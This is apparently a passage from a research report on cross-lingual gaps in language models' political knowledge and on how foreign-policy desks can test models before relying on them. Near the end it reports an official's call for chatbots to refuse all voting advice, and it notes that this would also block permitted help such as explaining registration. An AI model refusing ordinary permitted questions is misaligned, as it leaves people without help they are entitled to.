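|---|---|---|
| The fact was missing from the training text | Give the model the opening of a document that contains the fact and let it continue | It can't complete the fact in any language |
| The model stored the fact but can't reach it in this language | Ask in several languages, then add hints that don't contain the answer | It is right in one language and wrong in another, or a hint restores the answer |
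| The search missed the local source | Compare the model's own search with a supplied article | The errors disappear when it has the article |
| An expectation about the country outweighed the evidence | Supply an article that reports something surprising | The model gives the expected answer instead of the reported one |
| The translation or the marking was faulty | Have native speakers check questions and marks without seeing the scores | The question changed meaning, or a correct answer was marked wrong |

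Several causes can affect the same question. It makes sense to check the translation and marking first, since a faulty question makes all the other tests unreliable.

### Text missing from training

A fact that appears only a few times in the training text may influence a model's answer less than more common text does. When asked who governs a small Turkish province, the model may then name a better-known politician.

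Measuring this directly requires access to the training text. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used OLMo-7B, a small model with public training data. The study took 1,197 facts in 12 languages, including Turkish, and counted the documents that mentioned both halves of each fact, such as "France" and "Paris". The more documents there were, the more often the model got the fact right, with a correlation of 0.93 between the logarithm of the count and the success rate. In Russian, the model recalled nearly every fact that appeared in more than 1,000 documents.

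Frequency is a weaker guide to single facts. For each language, the researchers looked for the frequency cut-off that best separated facts the model would recall from those it wouldn't. The cut-off correctly sorted 84% of the Greek facts but only 64% of the Turkish ones, and the model got 373 Turkish facts right that fell below it. Liu and colleagues attribute most such cases to transfer from English. These cases were concentrated in questions with few possible answers, such as which continent a place is in, where a lucky guess is also more likely. The counts are also less reliable for languages that share an alphabet, because a pair like "France" and "Paris" looks the same in English and French.

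A model's size also affects how many facts it stores. Calderon and colleagues found that Gemma 3 1B had not stored 85% of the facts they tested, compared with 23% for the 27B version. A fact missing from a small model may therefore have appeared in its training text, but too rarely for a model of that size to retain.

Outsiders can use Calderon and colleagues' completion test on any model. The tester gives the model a passage that stops just before a fact, such as a newspaper report on the Turkish cabinet formed in June 2023, cut off before the finance minister's name. The fact counts as stored if more than half of eight answers are right, either when the model continues the passage or when it answers a question about it. The tester switches off reasoning so that the model can't work out the answer from other facts.

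The test can err in both directions. The model may fail to continue this page even though it learned the name from others, or it may continue the page correctly by guessing an easy name. Running the original set of questions on a leading model cost about $500, so a smaller political version would be affordable.

### Facts stored in one language but out of reach in another

A model can learn a fact from Turkish pages and fail to produce it when someone asks in English. Goldman, Shaham and colleagues (2025) tested this in *ECLeKTic* with facts from Wikipedia articles that exist in only one of 12 languages. They wrote 384 questions, translated each into the other 11 languages and had people check the translations. Gemini 2.0 Pro, the best of eight models overall, answered just over 41% of the questions correctly in both the source language and the language of the translated question. When it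 answered correctly in the source language, it also answered the translated question correctly 65% of the time.

The researchers then gave Gemini 2.0 Flash increasingly specific hints.

| What the model received | Share of facts carried over |
|---|---|
| Question only | 62% |
| General hint to use knowledge from another language | 64% |
| Name of the source language | 70% |
| Title of the source article | 76% |
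| The article itself | 96% |

The name of a language doesn't contain the answer, so the 8-point rise from the question alone suggests that the model had stored those facts but couldn't retrieve them. A title can reveal more because it includes the subject's name in its original spelling.

When a model draws on knowledge learned in another language, a shared script seems to matter more than how closely the two languages are related. In *Large Reasoning Models Struggle to Transfer Parametric Knowledge Across Scripts*, Bandarkar, Ansell and Cohn (2026) tested five reasoning models, including GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen3-235B, on Goldman and colleagues' questions and on a second set. After allowing for each model's ability to read the language, accuracy was 12 to 13 points higher when the question and the source shared a script. Belonging to the same language family made no significant difference.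 A model questioned in English should therefore recall facts learned in Turkish, which uses Latin letters, more easily than facts learned in Ukrainian or Amharic.

Names explain part of this. *On the Entity-Level Alignment in Crosslingual Consistency* (2025) found that models answered more consistently across languages when they matched the names of people and places better. Bandarkar and colleagues supplied the key name in its original language at the start of the model's reasoning. For Qwen3-235B, this cut the difference between same-script and cross-script questions from 6.6 points to 4.1. It helped two other models less, so most of the difference remained. The translations may cause some of the rest, because rare names often have no agreed spelling in another alphabet.

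Reasoning in a particular language can also help a model recall a fact. *Cross-Lingual Exploration for Parametric Knowledge* (Diskind, Trainin and colleagues, 2026) tested six models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 4.1 Fast. The table gives the gains in accuracy over answering directly.

| Language in which the model reasoned | Facts on only one language's Wikipedia | Facts on every tested Wikipedia |
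|---|---|---|
| Language of the question | +6 points | +7 points |
| English | +9 points | +12 points |
| Language the model chose after considering where the fact came from | +15 points | +16 points |

The third method takes about as much computation as the first, so the extra reasoning alone does not explain its larger gain. It also did slightly better than telling the model the source article's language (53.1% against 51.0%). An analyst can try this by asking the model to consider which language a fact is best documented in and to reason in that language. The models tested are no longer the newest, and stronger ones may gain less.

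Another possibility is that the model finds the answer but fails to put it into the language of the question. *PolyFact* (von Rad, Arts and colleagues, 2026) summarises research that traced answers through a model's layers and found that the correct answer appeared midway but was lost in the later layers. Asking for the answer in English tests for this, and it barely changed Afolabi and colleagues' scores for the Nigerian languages.

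Small models, at least, rarely answer the same question correctly in many languages. Von Rad and colleagues asked Qwen-2.5-7B about 2,000 multiple-choice questions in 12 languages. Its accuracy averaged 54% in the nine languages with more online text and 42% in the other three, but it got only 5.3% of the facts right in all 12. That share would be about 0.03% if its success in each language were independent of the others, so the model shares some knowledge across languages, but far from all of it.

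Training models to be consistent helped unevenly. One method added 6.5 points to the share of facts answered correctly in every language but barely improved Qwen's open-ended answers. Another raised accuracy on open-ended questions by 9.4 points in the languages used in training and by 8.2 in others, but improved consistency less.

Newer models have not clearly solved the problem either. Bajpai and colleagues tested 20 models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Flash. Newer models carried over nearly all of their mathematical reasoning from English, with a median slope of 0.97 compared with 0.90 for older ones, but they showed no such improvement on Goldman and colleagues' factual questions. GPT-OSS-120B answered 25.4% of these correctly in other languages and GPT-OSS-20B answered 18.0%, but both carried over about the same proportion from English, with a slope of about 0.82. A user would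 still notice the 7-point difference, so the slope should not replace plain accuracy.

A researcher can look for this cause in a political test by asking each question ten times in every language. Facts that the model usually gets right in Turkish but wrong in English are candidates. Asking about these again with reasoning switched on is a useful check, because Calderon and colleagues found that reasoning recovered 40–65% of the stored facts that models couldn't recall directly, but only 5–20% of facts they hadn't stored.

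### Local sources that the search missed

Search can make up for a fact that is missing from training, but only if it finds the right page. When strong models receive that page, its language seems to matter little. *Where's Waldo?* gave eight models two documents about the same subject, one in English and one in French, Chinese, Japanese, Korean or Bengali. Only the non-English document contained the fact they needed. Five large models, including GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.3, did about as well when the question was in English as when it was in that document's language. Three small open models did 12 to 18 points worse when the question was in English. In the fact-checking study, models judged nearly every claim correctly once they had the right article. Together, these results suggest that strong models fail mostly because they don't get the right page.

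The two-document test was easier than real searching because the right page was always there. To measure what the search itself contributes, a researcher can ask the same questions with the model's own search and with a supplied article:

part due to search = gap with the model's own search − gap with the right article

The search log then shows whether the model never searched in Turkish, searched but didn't get the page in its results, or got the page but didn't open it. The remedy differs for each. A user can ask for Turkish search terms, for example, but can't change how the search engine ranks pages.

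### An expectation that outweighs the evidence

A model can also read the right source and still give the answer favored by its priors, the expectations it formed in training. *Inference-Time Steering for Cross-Lingual Factual Consistency in LLMs* (2026) reports that when a person has two nationalities, models often give the one best known in the English-speaking world, though their choice can change sharply with the language of the question. Mor-Lan and colleagues also found that models leaned more toward American answers after they were trained to follow instructions.

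These results show that models have priors about countries, but not that the priors outweigh the evidence a model is given, because the models had no documents to read. Direct evidence that they do is weaker. For instance, adding event counts made conflict forecasts worse, but the wording of the task could explain that.

*Where's Waldo?* ran a closely related test, altering the English document so that it contradicted the non-English one on a name, date or number. The test used only events after each model's knowledge cutoff and questions that the model got wrong without documents, so prior knowledge could have little effect. On average, the models gave the non-English document's version 56 points more often when asked in that document's language than when asked in English. When the researchers swapped the two versions, GPT-5.5 gave the English document's version 76.5% of the time when asked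 in English and 20.4% when asked in the other language.

The language of a question can therefore determine which of two conflicting sources a model relies on. Someone who asks in English about a disputed arrest in Dhaka could get the English press's account, while someone who asks in Bengali gets the local one, and both might never learn that the sources disagree. Further training nearly removed this preference in the three small open models, but it relied on knowing which version was the original, and an analyst with two conflicting news reports usually doesn't know which one is right.

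Researchers can test for a prior about a country by giving a model an article about something true and surprising. For example, they could give a report of Tisza's victory in Hungary's 2026 election to a model whose training ended before the election, and ask which party will lead the government. If the model answers Fidesz, it has followed its prior instead of the article, unless it misread the report. Repeating the test with invented names for the country and parties shows whether it did. Keeping the question and the article in the same language avoids confusing a prior with a preference for one language. True events work better than invented ones, because a model that rejects a false report may be right to do so.

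### Faulty translations and markers

A gap in scores can come from errors in the test rather than a gap in the model's knowledge. In *Mind the Gap... or Not?*, Peter, Vilar and colleagues (2025) examined why GPT-5 scored 97.6% on school maths problems in English but only 80.0% in French. The marking software expected English number formats, so it read the French "2.000" as 2 instead of two thousand. Allowing for French formats raised the French score by about 10 points, and correcting the questions raised it by another 8.4. Together, these fixes cut the gap from 17.6 points to 1.2.

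The same mistakes could easily affect questions about vote totals, budgets or death tolls. Gemma 3 27B's Bengali score rose from 45.2% to 91.2% after the corrections, mainly because the software hadn't recognised Bengali digits. Some translations had also changed the question. One German version asked how many girls were in the scouts, while the English asked how many were not.

Peter and colleagues found faulty translations by looking for questions that most of the strong models got wrong. They retranslated and retested these questions until models could solve them. This works for maths problems that the models can already solve in English. It would be risky for political facts, because models may fail a question about a Turkish mayor in Turkish because they don't know the answer, and rewriting it until they succeed would hide a real gap. Native speakers should check all the questions, or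 a random sample of them, without knowing which ones the models got wrong.

Researchers can divide a gap among its sources. *OmnilingualGAIA2* (Caciolai, Huguet Cabot and colleagues, 2026) tested seven AI agents on tasks such as handling email and calendars on a simulated phone, in English and ten other languages. Every agent did worse outside English. The gap ranged from 8.8 points for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 18.4 for a small Qwen model, with Claude Opus 4.7 at 9.1. The researchers sorted failures with an automatic procedure and had three native-speaking linguists examine the agents' logs. They attributed 55% of the gap to the agents themselves, 35% to faulty translations and 10% to marking errors.

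If those proportions held for Opus 4.7, about 5 of its 9.1 points would come from the model's own failures. The tasks were machine-translated and not about politics, so the shares would differ in another test. But in a political study that relied on unchecked machine translation, a third of the language gap might also come from the translations.

Caciolai and colleagues also checked their marker against people's judgements in each language using Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Kappa ranged from 0.886 in Turkish to 0.971 in English and Chinese. Even this small difference can matter if the language gap is only a few points.

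A simpler check is to use only questions whose answer is a year, because software can compare the digits without a model judging the answer. *Rethinking Cross-lingual Gaps from a Statistical Viewpoint* (2025) did this with the roughly 18% of Goldman and colleagues' questions that ask for a year. If the gap is as large on these questions as on the others, the marking model is probably not the cause. The software still has to allow for local conventions. For example, Thailand's official calendar runs 543 years ahead of the Gregorian calendar, so a correct answer in Thai may give 2566 for 2023.

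### What outsiders cannot settle

Without the training data, outsiders cannot say for certain whether a model never saw a fact or saw it too rarely to retain it, because the completion test shows only what the model can reproduce. They also cannot tell whether the developer removed the relevant pages when it filtered the data, or how much of the material on a country's politics came from state media.

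They also can't tell which language a model learned a fact from. Goldman and colleagues assume that a subject without a Wikipedia article in a language gets little attention on that language's web. The assumption is reasonable for their example, an actor who dubs Brad Pitt into German. It is less safe for politics, because news agencies may have reported on a Turkish mayor in English even if English Wikipedia has no article about him.

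Better scores are also hard to interpret. Newer models may carry over more knowledge from English, or their training text may have included the test questions. Bajpai and colleagues acknowledge that their measure can't distinguish the two. Testing models on questions written after their release reduces this problem.

The most important open question is whether adding text about a country would close its gap. Liu and colleagues had the full training data and still found only a correlation. Showing cause and effect would require training the same model with and without the extra text. Outsiders can approximate this, as Waight and colleagues did with state media, by further training an open model on, say, 10,000 Turkish news articles and testing it on facts from those articles. This has the same weakness as their experiment, since all the new text comes at the end of training.

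Developers could answer some of these questions without releasing their data. Researchers could give them a list of politicians, parties and offices, and the developers could report how many training documents in each language mention each one. Researchers could then compare these counts with the model's errors, as Liu and colleagues did for OLMo.

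## Deciding whether to use a model as an analyst or adviser

Governments already use language models for foreign affairs. The US State Department has trained about 55,000 people in generative AI and expanded StateChat, its internal AI platform, across the department, according to Nextgov/FCW's *How the State Department is Putting AI to Work*. In November 2026 the Russian envoy Kirill Dmitriev said that AI helps prepare for negotiations. He explained that a user can ask a model to draft a diplomatic agreement and then ask how to make it reflect Russia's position more closely, according to the Russian news site АПН's *Искусственный интеллект помогает формулировать российскую позицию в дипломатических переговорах* (2026).

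German public bodies use models to summarise policy documents and answer questions about legal texts. More than 1 million of the country's roughly 5.4 million public employees are due to retire by 2030, which adds to the pressure to automate. Dalerci and colleagues, who work with such bodies, observe that managers often choose a model because its release got wide press coverage or it comes from their own country.

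Use by aid agencies is harder to document. Nemkova writes that humanitarian systems increasingly rely on language models for conflict warnings, displacement forecasts and allocating resources, but gives no count. One work Nemkova cites, on the UN refugee agency's predictions of displacement in Somalia, dates from 2022, when few people had used a chatbot. Newsrooms' use is visible to readers. The media researcher Felix Simon (2026) reports in *AI is becoming an information gateway* that, in a survey of nine countries, 24% of people had seen a label in the past week marking some content as made by AI, and 20% had seen a bullet-point AI summary of the news.

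Chatbots are still a minor source of news for the public. Across 48 markets, 10% of people used them for news each week, up from 7% a year earlier (Reuters Institute, *Overview and key findings of the 2026 Digital News Report*, 2026). The share doubled to 14% in South Korea and 12% in Greece but did not grow in the US, the UK, France or Germany. Most of the growth came from parts of Asia, Africa, Latin America and Southern and Eastern Europe (Reuters Institute, *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news*, 2026). News use of chatbots is therefore growing fastest in regions that include many of the countries where models are weaker. The African figures are rough because the samples in Kenya, Nigeria and South Africa represent younger English speakers (Reuters Institute, *Country and market data*, 2026).

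Few users check the sources. Across 27 markets, 9% of people used chatbots for news, but only 4% said they always or often clicked through to the original story. Users are also more likely to trust news from chatbots, with 44% trusting it compared with 17% of non-users.

Some people also want help with voting. In the week before the Scottish election of May 2026, 7% of survey respondents, and 13% of those aged 16 to 24, had used a chatbot to help decide their vote (Luxton, Frelin and colleagues, *From chatbots to the ballotbox*, 2026). One in ten of 1,220 Dutch people surveyed before their 2025 election said they were likely to ask AI for advice on candidates, parties or issues (AlgoSoc, *1 in 10 Dutch citizens are likely to ask AI*, 2025). In the US, 15% of 1,892 registered voters planned to seek political information from chatbots (caucusai, *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?*, 2026).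 All three surveys were in rich countries with plenty of other information.

### Naming the task

A model can do one job well and another badly, so "Is this model good at Congolese politics?" is too broad a question. For example, a three-person desk at a European foreign ministry that follows elections in the Democratic Republic of the Congo might want a model to summarise the morning's Congolese press, look up candidates and election rules, warn of violence, or find weaknesses in the desk's own briefings.

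Models are most reliable when they are given the text to work from, so summarizing the press is a promising use. Looking up a provincial official is harder because little text mentions such officials. The evidence is weakest for forecasting violence, since no test has shown that a current model can do it for Congo.

The Lowy Institute's *Claude for Clausewitz?* suggests that foreign policy analysts have more to gain from having a model stress-test their arguments than from having it write for them. This is also safer, because an analyst who knows the country can discard a bad objection. Using a model to advise someone who doesn't know the country is riskier, because a minister who asks which opposition leader to meet, or a voter who asks which party to choose, may be unable to spot a mistake.

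### Pricing the errors

If the desk warns of violence and none comes, the embassy has moved people for nothing. If it misses an escalation, election observers could be caught in the fighting. Suppose the ministry judges a missed escalation to be five times as bad as a false alarm. Given a reliable probability p, it should issue a warning when:

p > cost of a false alarm ÷ (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss) = 1 ÷ (1 + 5) ≈ 17%

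The ministry's weights can also be used to score a model that only answers yes or no. The table applies them to the monthly predictions in Nemkova's 22-country test for four African countries where French is an official or working language. Each false alarm adds 1 to the total and each missed escalation adds 5, so lower totals are better. The counts of false alarms and misses follow from the precision and recall that Nemkova published for each country and coverage group.

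| Country (escalations in 30 months) | Warn every month | Never warn | GPT-4o, given name and dates | Llama 3.3, also given event counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burkina Faso (10) | 20 | 50 | 20 | 22 |
| Central African Republic (9) | 21 | 45 | 39 | 21 |
| DR Congo (7) | 23 | 35 | 28 | 43 |
| Mali (9) | 21 | 45 | 21 | 49 |
| All four | 85 | 175 | 108 | 135 |

Neither model does better than warning every month, which in practice means keeping precautions in place all the time. If a miss were twice as bad as a false alarm, never warning would have the lowest total loss, at 70. Llama with event counts has the lowest loss of the four options only if a miss is between about 2.1 and 2.6 times as bad as a false alarm. Few ministries could judge the relative harm that precisely, so these forecasts are of almost no practical use to them.

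Llama's results also differ between neighbouring countries. It was right in 7 of its 14 alarms for Burkina Faso but only 1 of its 10 for Mali, though with so few alarms the difference could be chance. Both models date from 2024, so a current system might do better. A desk can check this by doing the same calculation for a current system.

The consequences of an error depend on the job. A newspaper that misnames a candidate has to publish a correction, while a company that confuses two politicians with similar names might break sanctions.

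### Testing on the country itself

A model's average score across countries does little to predict how well it will do on any one country. The Dutch data protection authority compared chatbots' voting advice with StemWijzer and Kieskompas, two established voting tools. In more than 56% of cases, the chatbots' top match was either the far-right PVV or the left-wing alliance GroenLinks–PvdA, and for one chatbot the share was over 80%. AlgoSoc reports that several other parties hardly appeared, even when a voter's positions matched theirs perfectly.

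Results can also differ at the local level. The authority later tested five models, including ChatGPT and Claude, on municipal elections, where parties that exist in only one town often do well. Fewer than 1% of the recommendations named a specific local party, according to the company blog Beeble. A ministry that follows Congo's provinces therefore can't rely on a test about the presidency.

The desk should test the model with separate questions about new parties. The news site GMX reports that in the Hungarian test by the group Liberties, ChatGPT failed to recommend the new party Tisza in 90% of cases where the voter profile matched the party's policies. Congolese parties regroup into new alliances before most elections, so the test should cover the latest ones.

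Dalerci and colleagues warn against relying on translated American test questions or on published ones, which may have been in a model's training data. The Congo desk should therefore write its own questions and keep them private.

The organization could write 250 dated questions using the electoral commission's publications and official decrees, with at least half about the provinces, and ask each in French and English. It should test the product it plans to buy, with web search on if analysts will have it. For the press summaries, it could take 250 articles and have an analyst list the points each summary must include. At ten minutes per article, grading takes one person about a week.

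Forecasts are much harder for one desk to test. A year of monthly forecasts for Congo gives 12 results, perhaps three of them escalations. Forecasting each of the 26 provinces gives 312 results a year, but violence often spreads between provinces, so they provide less evidence than 312 independent results would. The desk could record the model's forecasts for a year without acting on them.

### Choosing an alternative and a pass mark

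A model is best compared with whatever the desk would do without it. For Hungary's 2026 election, a ministry could have read the forecast of Good Judgment's superforecasters, who on 11 April, the day before the vote, gave a 67% chance that the governing Fidesz party would not win a majority (EDMO's *Before and after the Hungarian elections*). For a governor's race in Kasaï, there may be no comparable published forecast, and the desk might have to phone the embassy or go without an answer.

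An embassy colleague might answer such questions correctly about 90% of the time but take a day to do it. The desk might then accept a model that is at least as accurate. Because a less accurate model could score 90% by luck, the pass mark should be somewhat higher. A model that is right 90% of the time would get 233 or more of 250 questions right only about one time in 20, so 233 is a reasonable pass mark. By similar reasoning, a desk that wants serious errors in fewer than 5% of its summaries should accept a model only if at most 6 of 250 test summaries contain one.

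The results in this table are invented, except for the last row, which uses the costs calculated from Nemkova's figures.

| Job | Alternative | Pass mark | Result | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarise the Congolese press | An analyst with time to read a third of the articles | At most 6 serious errors in 250 | 5 | Use, with links to the articles |
| Look up facts, asked in French | An embassy colleague who replies the next day | 233 right of 250 | 236 | Use, but confirm names before they reach a minister |
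| Look up facts, asked in English | The same colleague | 233 right of 250 | 219 | Don't use |
| Warn of violence | Permanent precautions | A cost below 23 | 23 or more | Don't use |

Published average error rates are a poor standard for deciding whether a model is accurate enough to use. Bloomberg Government reported a 36% error rate for chatbots' election answers, and a model with half that rate would still be wrong about once in every five or six answers.

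### Repeating the test after each update

Developers replace models every few months, so a passing result applies only to the version the desk tested. Access through a programming interface often lets the desk choose a fixed version, while a consumer app can change without notice. The rules for these products also change, so ITS Rio repeated its Brazilian election test in May 2026, about two months after new rules took effect.

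Asking the new version the same questions makes small changes easier to detect. The desk counts the answers that went from right to wrong and those that went from wrong to right. The change is probably real if the difference between the two counts is more than about twice the square root of their sum. If 20 answers got worse and 6 improved, the difference is 14 and the threshold is about 10, so the new version is probably worse. The desk should also replace some questions each time to include new ministers and recent votes.

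### Supplying sources and comparing languages

Giving the model the right documents is the remedy with the best evidence. In Coelho and colleagues' test, models judged claims about Africa almost perfectly once they had the source article, though that task was easy. The desk could supply articles from Congolese outlets such as Radio Okapi and Actualité.cd instead of relying on a search engine. It would need to balance the outlets, because a model given only pro-government newspapers will faithfully summarise their account. The original links matter too, because tests by Ki and colleagues suggest that models can be less likely to credit sources in languages such as Swahili.

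More information does not always improve forecasts. When Nemkova gave Llama recent event counts for Congo, the model raised eight alarms, all of them false.

Asking a model the same question in two languages takes little effort and can reveal errors. If the French and English answers name different candidates, at least one is wrong or out of date, and an analyst knows to check. Agreement is weaker evidence that the answers are right, because both may rely on the same mistaken page. In the invented Turkish example, comparing answers would flag the 20% of facts that the model got right in only one language, but could miss some of the 16% it got wrong in both. No study seems to have measured how many political errors this method catches in practice.

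### Expert review, refusals and regional models

Country experts can catch errors that no automatic check would find. Czech journalists, for example, recognised a source of Russian disinformation among the citations. But checking is slow, and the broadcasters' journalists spent up to several hours on a single answer. Random checks save time but catch few errors. If a desk gets 300 answers a month and 5% are wrong, an expert who checks 30 of them will find one or two of the 15 errors on average and has about a one-in-five chance of finding none. Random checks are therefore useful for tracking the error rate over several months, but answers that will influence a decision need individual review. Good translation also matters for review, and Rahimi (2026), in *The False Hope Of AI For Warzone Language Needs*, warns against relying on AI translation in war zones.

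Van der Burgt, a Dutch data protection official, argued that chatbots should refuse to give voting advice, just as they refuse to help build improvised weapons (Euronews (2025)). This protects voters from bad recommendations, but refusing all election questions would also stop a chatbot from explaining how to register. Rules against such advice may also be ineffective, as in Brazil, where the share of answers that ranked candidates rose after the electoral court banned chatbots from ranking them.

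A model is more useful to an analyst if it declines only the parts of a question it lacks evidence for. When a West Virginia voter asked ChatGPT about his state's Senate race, it described one candidate's record on immigration. It added that the other candidate had published less on the subject, so it had not assumed without evidence that she held her party's usual positions (NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026)). The Congo desk could ask for the same behaviour by telling the model to write "not found" when its documents contain no answer. The desk should measure how often the model does this and how accurate the remaining answers are, because a model that declines many questions can still be wrong on the rest, as Claude Sonnet often was in the test on Japanese and South Korean parties.

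The evidence for choosing a regional model is weak. Dalerci and colleagues found that no model was best at every German administrative task, and call domestic origin an unreliable reason to choose a model. In South Korea, LG's model was further from the real election result than a Chinese one. A regional model may still be worth including in the local test, particularly if an organisation needs to run it on its own computers, but it should meet the same pass mark.

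### Publishing results by language and country

Most organisations lack the resources to test a model fully for every country, so it would help them if developers published their own results. The European Broadcasting Union has called for figures by language and market. Nemkova proposes that conflict forecasters report scores separately for neglected and heavily covered countries, which requires no new data. Developers could also publish what share of their training text discusses each conflict zone. GPT-4o caught only one of seven escalations in Somalia, and Nemkova points out that an aid agency could not have learned this from any document the developer publishes.

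There is no evidence yet that publication leads developers to narrow the gaps, but it would still show buyers which countries most need a local test.

### Whether a weak tool is better than none

One view is that a model doesn't need to match a good analyst, because many places don't have one. Luxton and colleagues suggest that chatbots may make political information more accessible to people who feel left out of politics. American voters told NPR that they use chatbots for minor races that get little news coverage. A small aid organisation in Bangui with nobody to read the day's reports may be much better off with a summary that contains an occasional error than with none. In countries with less press freedom, such as Turkey, users often ask chatbots how reliable a news source is, and their alternative may be government-controlled media.

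The opposing position is that uneven accuracy adds to existing neglect. Nemkova cites research by Thomas Eisensee and David Strömberg, who found that African disasters needed far more casualties than comparable Eastern European ones to get similar coverage on American television, and that news coverage affects aid. A model trained on that coverage could repeat the bias when advising where to send help. It could also give decision-makers a reason not to hire an analyst or pay a local reporter, which would leave even less text for later models to learn from.

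The disagreement is largely about what the model replaces. An agency that had no analyst gains something from decent summaries, but one that closes a post in Kinshasa because a chatbot seems adequate may lose the only person who could have noticed the chatbot's mistakes. Places with few analysts also have few people to check the answers, so a weak tool is easiest to justify for jobs where a non-expert can check the result, such as summaries with links to the articles.

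It doesn't apply to the conflict forecasts, for which simple statistical models and permanent precautions are cheap alternatives. A model that warns about seven neglected countries every month can't help an agency decide which one needs supplies first. Nemkova also cautions that these results aren't a reason to avoid language models in humanitarian work altogether.

### What providers and laws require

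Providers promise more about neutrality than about accuracy in each language, but a model that is neutral about Congolese parties could still give the wrong date for a vote. When NPR asked about election answers, OpenAI pointed to a page where it commits to monitoring bias so that ChatGPT's replies stay "politically neutral". Anthropic and Google did not respond.

In the European Union, Article 53 of the AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to document them and be transparent about them, but it does not set a level of accuracy for any language. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy from systems the Act classes as high-risk, also without mentioning languages. The Digital Services Act comes closer by requiring very large platforms and search engines to consider regional and linguistic aspects when they assess the risks their services pose, including risks to elections.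 But it covers chatbots only when they are part of such a service, and it concerns risks within the EU, so it probably would not cover a mistake about Congo in an answer to a user in Brussels.

Brazil's 2026 election rules go further, forbidding chatbots to recommend or rank candidates or give opinions on them, even when a user asks (The Star's *Chatbots at the ballot box* (2026)). In July the electoral court set out how internet companies, including providers of generative AI and chatbots, must draw up plans for reducing risks to the election (TSE's *Portaria nº 463* (2026)). A chatbot that obeys the ban could still get other facts wrong, such as polling hours.

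At a UN meeting in Geneva in July 2026, the European Broadcasting Union called for enforceable rules to hold AI companies accountable for the accuracy of AI-generated news (Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026)). Until such rules exist, a ministry or agency can put its own requirements in the contract, such as notice before the provider replaces the model and the right to keep the old version if the new one fails the desk's private test.
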